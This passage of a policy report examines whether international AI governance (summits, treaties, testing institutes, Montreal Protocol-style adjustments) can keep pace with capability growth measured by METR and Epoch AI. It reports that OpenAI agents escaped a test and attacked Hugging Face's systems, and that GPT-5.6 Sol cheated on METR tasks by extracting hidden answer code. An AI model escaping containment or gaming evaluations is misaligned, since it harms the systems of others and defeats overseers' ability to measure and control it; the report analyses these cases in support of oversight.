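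| US–China dialogue | Soft law at most | Nothing | Nobody |
| Norwegian and Finnish statement | Soft law that asks for an agency | Nothing yet | The agency, if governments create it |
| Scientists' letter | Agency | Containment standards, if governments give them legal force | Independent overseers |
| Manchester Compact | Probably soft law | Nothing, unless countries write it into their laws | Independent experts |

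### American objections

The American government had prepared a rival text before Burnham spoke at the UN. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that the US would press the group's members not to establish new oversight bodies. Later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that every G20 member had endorsed the non-binding "Carolina Principles" at a meeting in North Carolina. According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the principles call for sector-specific rules, no new AI regulators, and attention to what is lost when useful products are delayed. The leaders were due to adopt them formally in Miami.

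Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that policymakers should not treat every emerging technology as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem" and should write new rules only for situations that are really new, according to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*. This is sensible for most uses of AI. A banking regulator, for example, can supervise a bank's chatbot better than a new AI agency could. But no existing regulator was responsible for the OpenAI agents that escaped a test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, so that situation seems to deserve new rules by Kratsios's criterion.

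Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wanted governments to regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack weaken this argument against containment standards, but it remains a fair challenge to MIRI's draft, which would require the world to give up a great deal to prevent a disaster that nobody can show to be likely. Scher and colleagues reply that waiting for proof is unacceptable when the disaster would be irreversible.

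The US government also has a commercial interest, since nearly all the largest AI companies are American and new rules could delay their products. This makes it less likely to change its position, though it does not refute its arguments. President Trump has acknowledged some of the risks but has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

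The British government has adjusted its plans accordingly. A person familiar with its thinking told Politico that the government wanted more cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House. Britain, as a G20 member, also endorsed the Carolina Principles. The compact can be consistent with these principles if existing regulators apply its standards, but the agency that Norway, Finland and the scientists want would be much harder to reconcile with them.

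Treaties are also slow to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty intermittently over nine years. IPS Journal argues that governments can still act quickly in a crisis, citing the International Energy Agency, which they founded soon after the oil shock of the 1970s. The agency had a narrow task and members with similar interests, so it is a better precedent for an incident register than for a worldwide limit on AI training.

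### Doubts about China

Some British officials have suggested that Britain proceed with a "coalition of the willing". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that such a coalition needs to include the United States and China. Without them, it could set conditions for selling models in its members' markets, but it could not see what the leading developers were training.

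China has been more willing to sign international statements on AI than to cooperate on the issue. It endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and the Carolina Principles, none of which required it to open a laboratory to outside inspection. In the week it endorsed the Carolina Principles, a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China. The suspicion is mutual. According to Cyprus Mail, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks China is probably the country best equipped to carry out an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure.

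American restrictions on chip exports make a deal harder still. Lutnick saw no reason to ease them, and Amodei, who wants governments to cooperate on the pace of AI, has also pushed for tighter ones. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a limit on AI development was meant to preserve the American lead.

A training limit that applied equally to both countries would make the United States' advantage in computing power less valuable. The United States has about five times as much as China in the largest known AI clusters. China might therefore gain more from MIRI's draft than the United States would, if it trusted the inspections. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so neither would accept a voluntary register as proof. The incident channel requires much less trust, because each side can compare a report with an attack it has already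 seen on its own networks.

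## Measuring the arrangements against the pace of AI

Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree his Manchester Compact in November 2027, but concedes that the world cannot wait that long. Some forms of coordination are much quicker than others. Evaluators can test a new model in weeks, but the Network took well over a year to agree its first guidance, summits are up to 16 months apart, and treaties usually take several years. Whether any of this is fast enough depends on how quickly AI improves, and the available measures give different estimates.

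### How fast AI improves

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the agent completes half of all eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour ones. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

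*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that this growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days. For more recent models, the time horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

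By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks had become too short for the best models. In March, METR (2026) reported only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and said its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. On 8 May it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published new results with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

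A factor-of-two error in one model's time horizon equals about four months of progress at the recent rate, which matters little when judging a treaty that takes years. An error in the doubling time matters much more because it compounds.

Tests may also exaggerate how fast AI is improving at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compares METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. As Faisal reports his figures, the 80% time horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Naam finds that the gap has roughly tripled since June, so AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the tests. If the ratios stayed constant, performance at real work would lag about 20 months behind the tests but improve just as fast.

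Naam's objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check, such as choosing a good research project. Someone trying to break into a computer soon knows whether it worked, so the faster rate seems more relevant to hacking than to office work.

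Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. This can describe the same progress as doubling every four months, or three times a year, if each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. Neither rate measures danger, and a model can gain several points without becoming any better at helping someone make a weapon.

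### Weeks to test a model

METR, a non-profit that does similar work to the government institutes, explains how long each part takes. Its staff first set up access to the model and adjust the agent's software on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the agent six times on each of the main tasks, about 1,000 runs in total. This should take about a day, but the software often breaks and staff have to restart some runs. Several people then check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before Anthropic released it in September 2026 (METR, 2026).

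If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks, so a two-week test of one model is fast enough. Testing every model is harder because there are so many. Epoch AI's table lists 12 models that eight developers released in July 2026, and one team that spent two weeks on each would need almost six months. An institute can use several teams and skip the less capable models, but METR, which has limited staff, did not publish time horizons for some leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

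Extra time does not always make a test result clearer. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

Building new tests takes much longer than running existing ones. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking range, and GPT-6 Astra completed it the first time the institute used the range. METR published its longer tasks 196 days after warning that the old ones were too short. At the recent rate, the time horizon would have tripled in that time.

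AI could shorten this work if it could design good tests. METR asked models to design evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closer than the models of a year earlier.

Testing before release also comes too late for models that a company already uses internally. In autumn 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October.

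Outsiders cannot properly check that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that access like METR's still depends on company policies. A company that gives access late, or keeps the findings from the governments that need them, can therefore cause a longer delay than the test itself.

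### Twenty months to agree guidance

The Network first met in November 2024 and completed its first guidance on best practice 20 months later, around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to AISI. Over those 20 months, the time horizon grew 32-fold if it doubled every four months, or about ninefold at METR's slower rate. The best public model's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 137 to 162.

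Much of the guidance remains useful as models improve. However long a model can work, an evaluator should still keep logs and tune prompts on questions separate from those in the test. The delay does more harm where the subject has changed, as with agents, which the guidance does not yet cover.

Twenty months may also be a poor guide to how long the next document will take, because the members had to set up a new organisation and run three joint exercises before they knew what to recommend. After agreeing on the main points in San Diego in December 2025, they finished the text in only seven months. At the recent rate, a supplement on agents that also took seven months would still appear nearly two doublings after work on it began.

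### Longer gaps between summits

The table shows the number of days between the opening dates of consecutive summits. The time-horizon columns apply each doubling time to every gap. The index figures compare the best model available before each summit, and the last one assumes that the current trend continues until Geneva.

| | Days | Time horizon, doubling every four months | Time horizon, doubling every 196 days | Epoch AI's index |
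|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 202 | 3-fold | 2-fold | 3 points |
| Seoul to Paris | 265 | 4.5-fold | 2.6-fold | 14 points |
| Paris to New Delhi | 371 | 8-fold | 3.7-fold | 14 points |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 490 | 16-fold | 5.7-fold | 19 points |

Over 490 days, a quantity that doubles every four months grows about 16-fold (2⁴), while one that doubles every 196 days grows about 5.7-fold (2²·⁵).

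The four-month rate probably overstates progress between the first two summits. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. The three-point gain between Bletchley and Seoul is also within the index's margin of error. So governments held summits closest together when AI was improving most slowly, and spaced them further apart after progress sped up.

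By every measure, leaders in Geneva will face more change since their last summit than leaders in New Delhi did. The growth factor is twice as large at the four-month rate (16 against 8) and about 1.5 times as large at the slower rate. The gain on the index is about 1.4 times as large, mostly because the gap between summits is longer.

The case against the 16-month gap between the New Delhi and Geneva summits holds even at METR's slower rate of progress. At that rate, if a model could manage a two-hour task at the time of New Delhi, its successor could manage an 11-hour task by Geneva. If models' performance on real work improves much more slowly than their test results, as Naam argues, leaders lose less by waiting, but their institutes still have to deal with AI's faster progress in hacking.

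### Years to conclude a treaty

Treaties are even slower. The starting dates below are judgement calls, because an idea usually circulates for some time before a government formally proposes it.

| | Starting point | Agreed text | Entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | December 1953, President Eisenhower's speech to the UN | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
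| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961, UN resolution proposed by Ireland | July 1968 | March 1970 | 8 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985, mandate for negotiations | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |

At the recent rate, the time horizon would double about 11 times in the time the IAEA Statute or the Montreal Protocol took, and 25 times in the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took. Nobody can safely extrapolate that far. But even at the slower rate, it would double about seven times in under four years, so treaty limits written around the models of the day would probably apply to obsolete systems by the time the treaty took effect.

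Reaching agreement on the three treaties took up most of the time. Once governments had the text, the treaties took between 9 and 20 months to enter into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months, as long as the Network spent on non-binding guidance. Legal form therefore explains only part of the delay, though it can be a large part when governments are slow to ratify. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, for example, had not entered into force a year after it opened for signature.

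### How the Montreal Protocol changes its own limits

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and consumption of chemicals such as CFCs. Its negotiators expected the science to change, so they included a way to tighten the limits without a new round of ratification. Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, this works as follows:

1. The parties review the scientific evidence, which they must do at least every four years.
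2. If a party wants a tighter limit, the secretariat sends its proposal to all the others at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to agree by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting.
4. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies them, unless they choose another date. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes this rule.

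On 7 December 1995, for example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments in Vienna. Most of them took effect for all parties eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Adjustments made in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect the following September, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Including the six months' notice, a change can become binding about 14 months after a party proposes it, compared with almost four years for the original treaty.

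The procedure covers only substances already on the list. To add a new one, the parties must amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty with the same design could quickly tighten an existing limit on computing power but would take longer to add a limit on a newly discovered danger.

Fourteen months is also a long time in AI. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, the limit would have to drop to about 2.8 × 10²³ in 14 months to stay equally strict. The parties could avoid a yearly vote by writing a schedule of reductions into the treaty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol did this for CFCs, with a freeze followed by cuts of 20% and then 50%. Governments would then need to vote only if algorithms improved faster or more slowly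 than the schedule assumed.

The ozone treaty had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Inspectors can count tonnes of CFCs, a limited number of companies made them, and chemists found substitutes. Computing power can also be counted, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. States would also have to accept that others could outvote them, which the current American government is very unlikely to do. The ozone treaty's procedure shows that binding law can be revised within about a year, but only after states have agreed to be bound.

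### Whether more frequent meetings would help

If leaders met twice as often, so that the next gap was 245 days instead of 490, the time horizon would grow fourfold between meetings instead of 16-fold. A mistaken decision would also last half as long before anyone could correct it.

The Seoul commitments show that a deadline can help. Several companies published safety frameworks in the months before the Paris deadline, but hardly any did afterwards. The New Delhi summit, a year later, set no similar deadline for the companies that had missed the first one.

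But a meeting is useful only if the participants have something to decide or check. The New Delhi declaration gave governments no measurable duty on severe risks, so they would have had none to review at an extra summit in August 2026. Frequent meetings may also have been a result of political interest rather than its cause. In 2023 and 2024, governments wanted to meet soon because they were worried about frontier AI. Meeting every six months would not by itself recreate that concern.

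UK AISI found soon enough to warn people that GPT-6 Astra had serious hacking abilities, which supports a related view that governments should rely on testing because it can keep up while rules cannot. But testers also fall behind when they have to build new tests, and they depend on others for access.

Rules also become outdated at different speeds. A computing threshold needs frequent revision, but a requirement that developers admit independent testers, or report a serious incident within three days, could remain useful for many years. Requiring developers to admit testers would also make testing faster by removing some of the bargaining over access, so a government doesn't have to choose between quick tests and slow rules.

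Events have recently prompted governments to act faster than scheduled meetings have. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By the end of September, the United States and China had announced an incident channel, 20 countries and the EU had called for an agency, and six companies had signed an accord at the White House. No summit in the series took place in those months. These three steps would be hard to explain without that summer's incidents, though the timing doesn't prove that the attack caused all of them.

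Quick responses to events have a weakness too, because governments tend to use whatever is ready. None of the three September initiatives was binding. The Montreal negotiators were better placed when scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, because governments had agreed two months earlier to negotiate a protocol. Regular meetings can prepare a text that governments adopt after a shock. Relying on shocks alone is a poor strategy for dangers that may be irreversible, because it means accepting the first harm.

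The forecasters quoted by Mother Jones doubt that much time remains to prepare. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects that in 2027 AI will rapidly improve itself in an "intelligence explosion". If he is right, this could begin before the Geneva summit. Mother Jones notes that many premises of such forecasts are hotly contested. Even without those premises, a decision due in November 2027 may come after the models it was meant to address.

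### Ways to act sooner

Adding a permanent secretariat would be the simplest change to the summit series. It could keep a list of promises, ask every signatory each year what it had done, and publish the answers. For example, it could have asked the companies that missed the Paris deadline for an explanation without waiting for another summit. It could also circulate proposals months before each meeting, as the Montreal secretariat does.

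Switzerland may be open to a secretariat. Albert Rosti, the Swiss minister who announced the Geneva summit, called the city "the natural home for this work", NDTV reported. But a secretariat cannot make leaders decide anything, and the American government has asked the G20 not to build new bodies to govern AI. A few officials seconded by past and future hosts might meet less resistance than a new organisation.

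Governments could also tie the timing of meetings to AI capabilities. Suppose ministers had to meet within 30 days whenever the best time horizon had quadrupled since their last meeting. They would meet about every eight months at the recent rate and every 13 months at METR's slower rate. Governments wouldn't have to agree beforehand on how fast AI would advance, because the schedule would adapt to its pace.

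This trigger would have failed in the summer of 2026, when METR's tasks could not reliably distinguish between time horizons above 16 hours. A single measure can also mislead if a model cheats, or if a company delays access to avoid setting off the trigger. It would be safer to use several triggers, such as a confirmed serious incident, two institutes finding the same dangerous ability, or a maximum gap of nine months even if nothing happens. They should start a discussion rather than an automatic ban, because the evidence will often be disputed. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes a similar problem for the *International AI Safety Report*, which now has updates between editions.

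If technical standards were delegated, fewer decisions would need leaders. Ministers could agree once that developers must test for dangerous hacking abilities, and let institutes revise the tests every few months. The International Maritime Organization uses a related method for ship safety. Amendments to the technical rules take effect on a set date unless enough states object beforehand, so a government that does nothing accepts the change.

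Institutes could not settle every question this way. They can measure how often a model completes an attack, but ministers should decide how much risk the public has to accept. Delegation also gives officials more power, especially if a country bars models that fail their tests. Governments could limit that power by publishing each draft and keeping the right to reject it within, say, 60 days.

The US government might accept delegation more readily than a new agency, because each country could apply the standards through its existing regulators. Delegation would still require institutes with enough staff to keep revising the tests, and governments willing to give the tests legal force.
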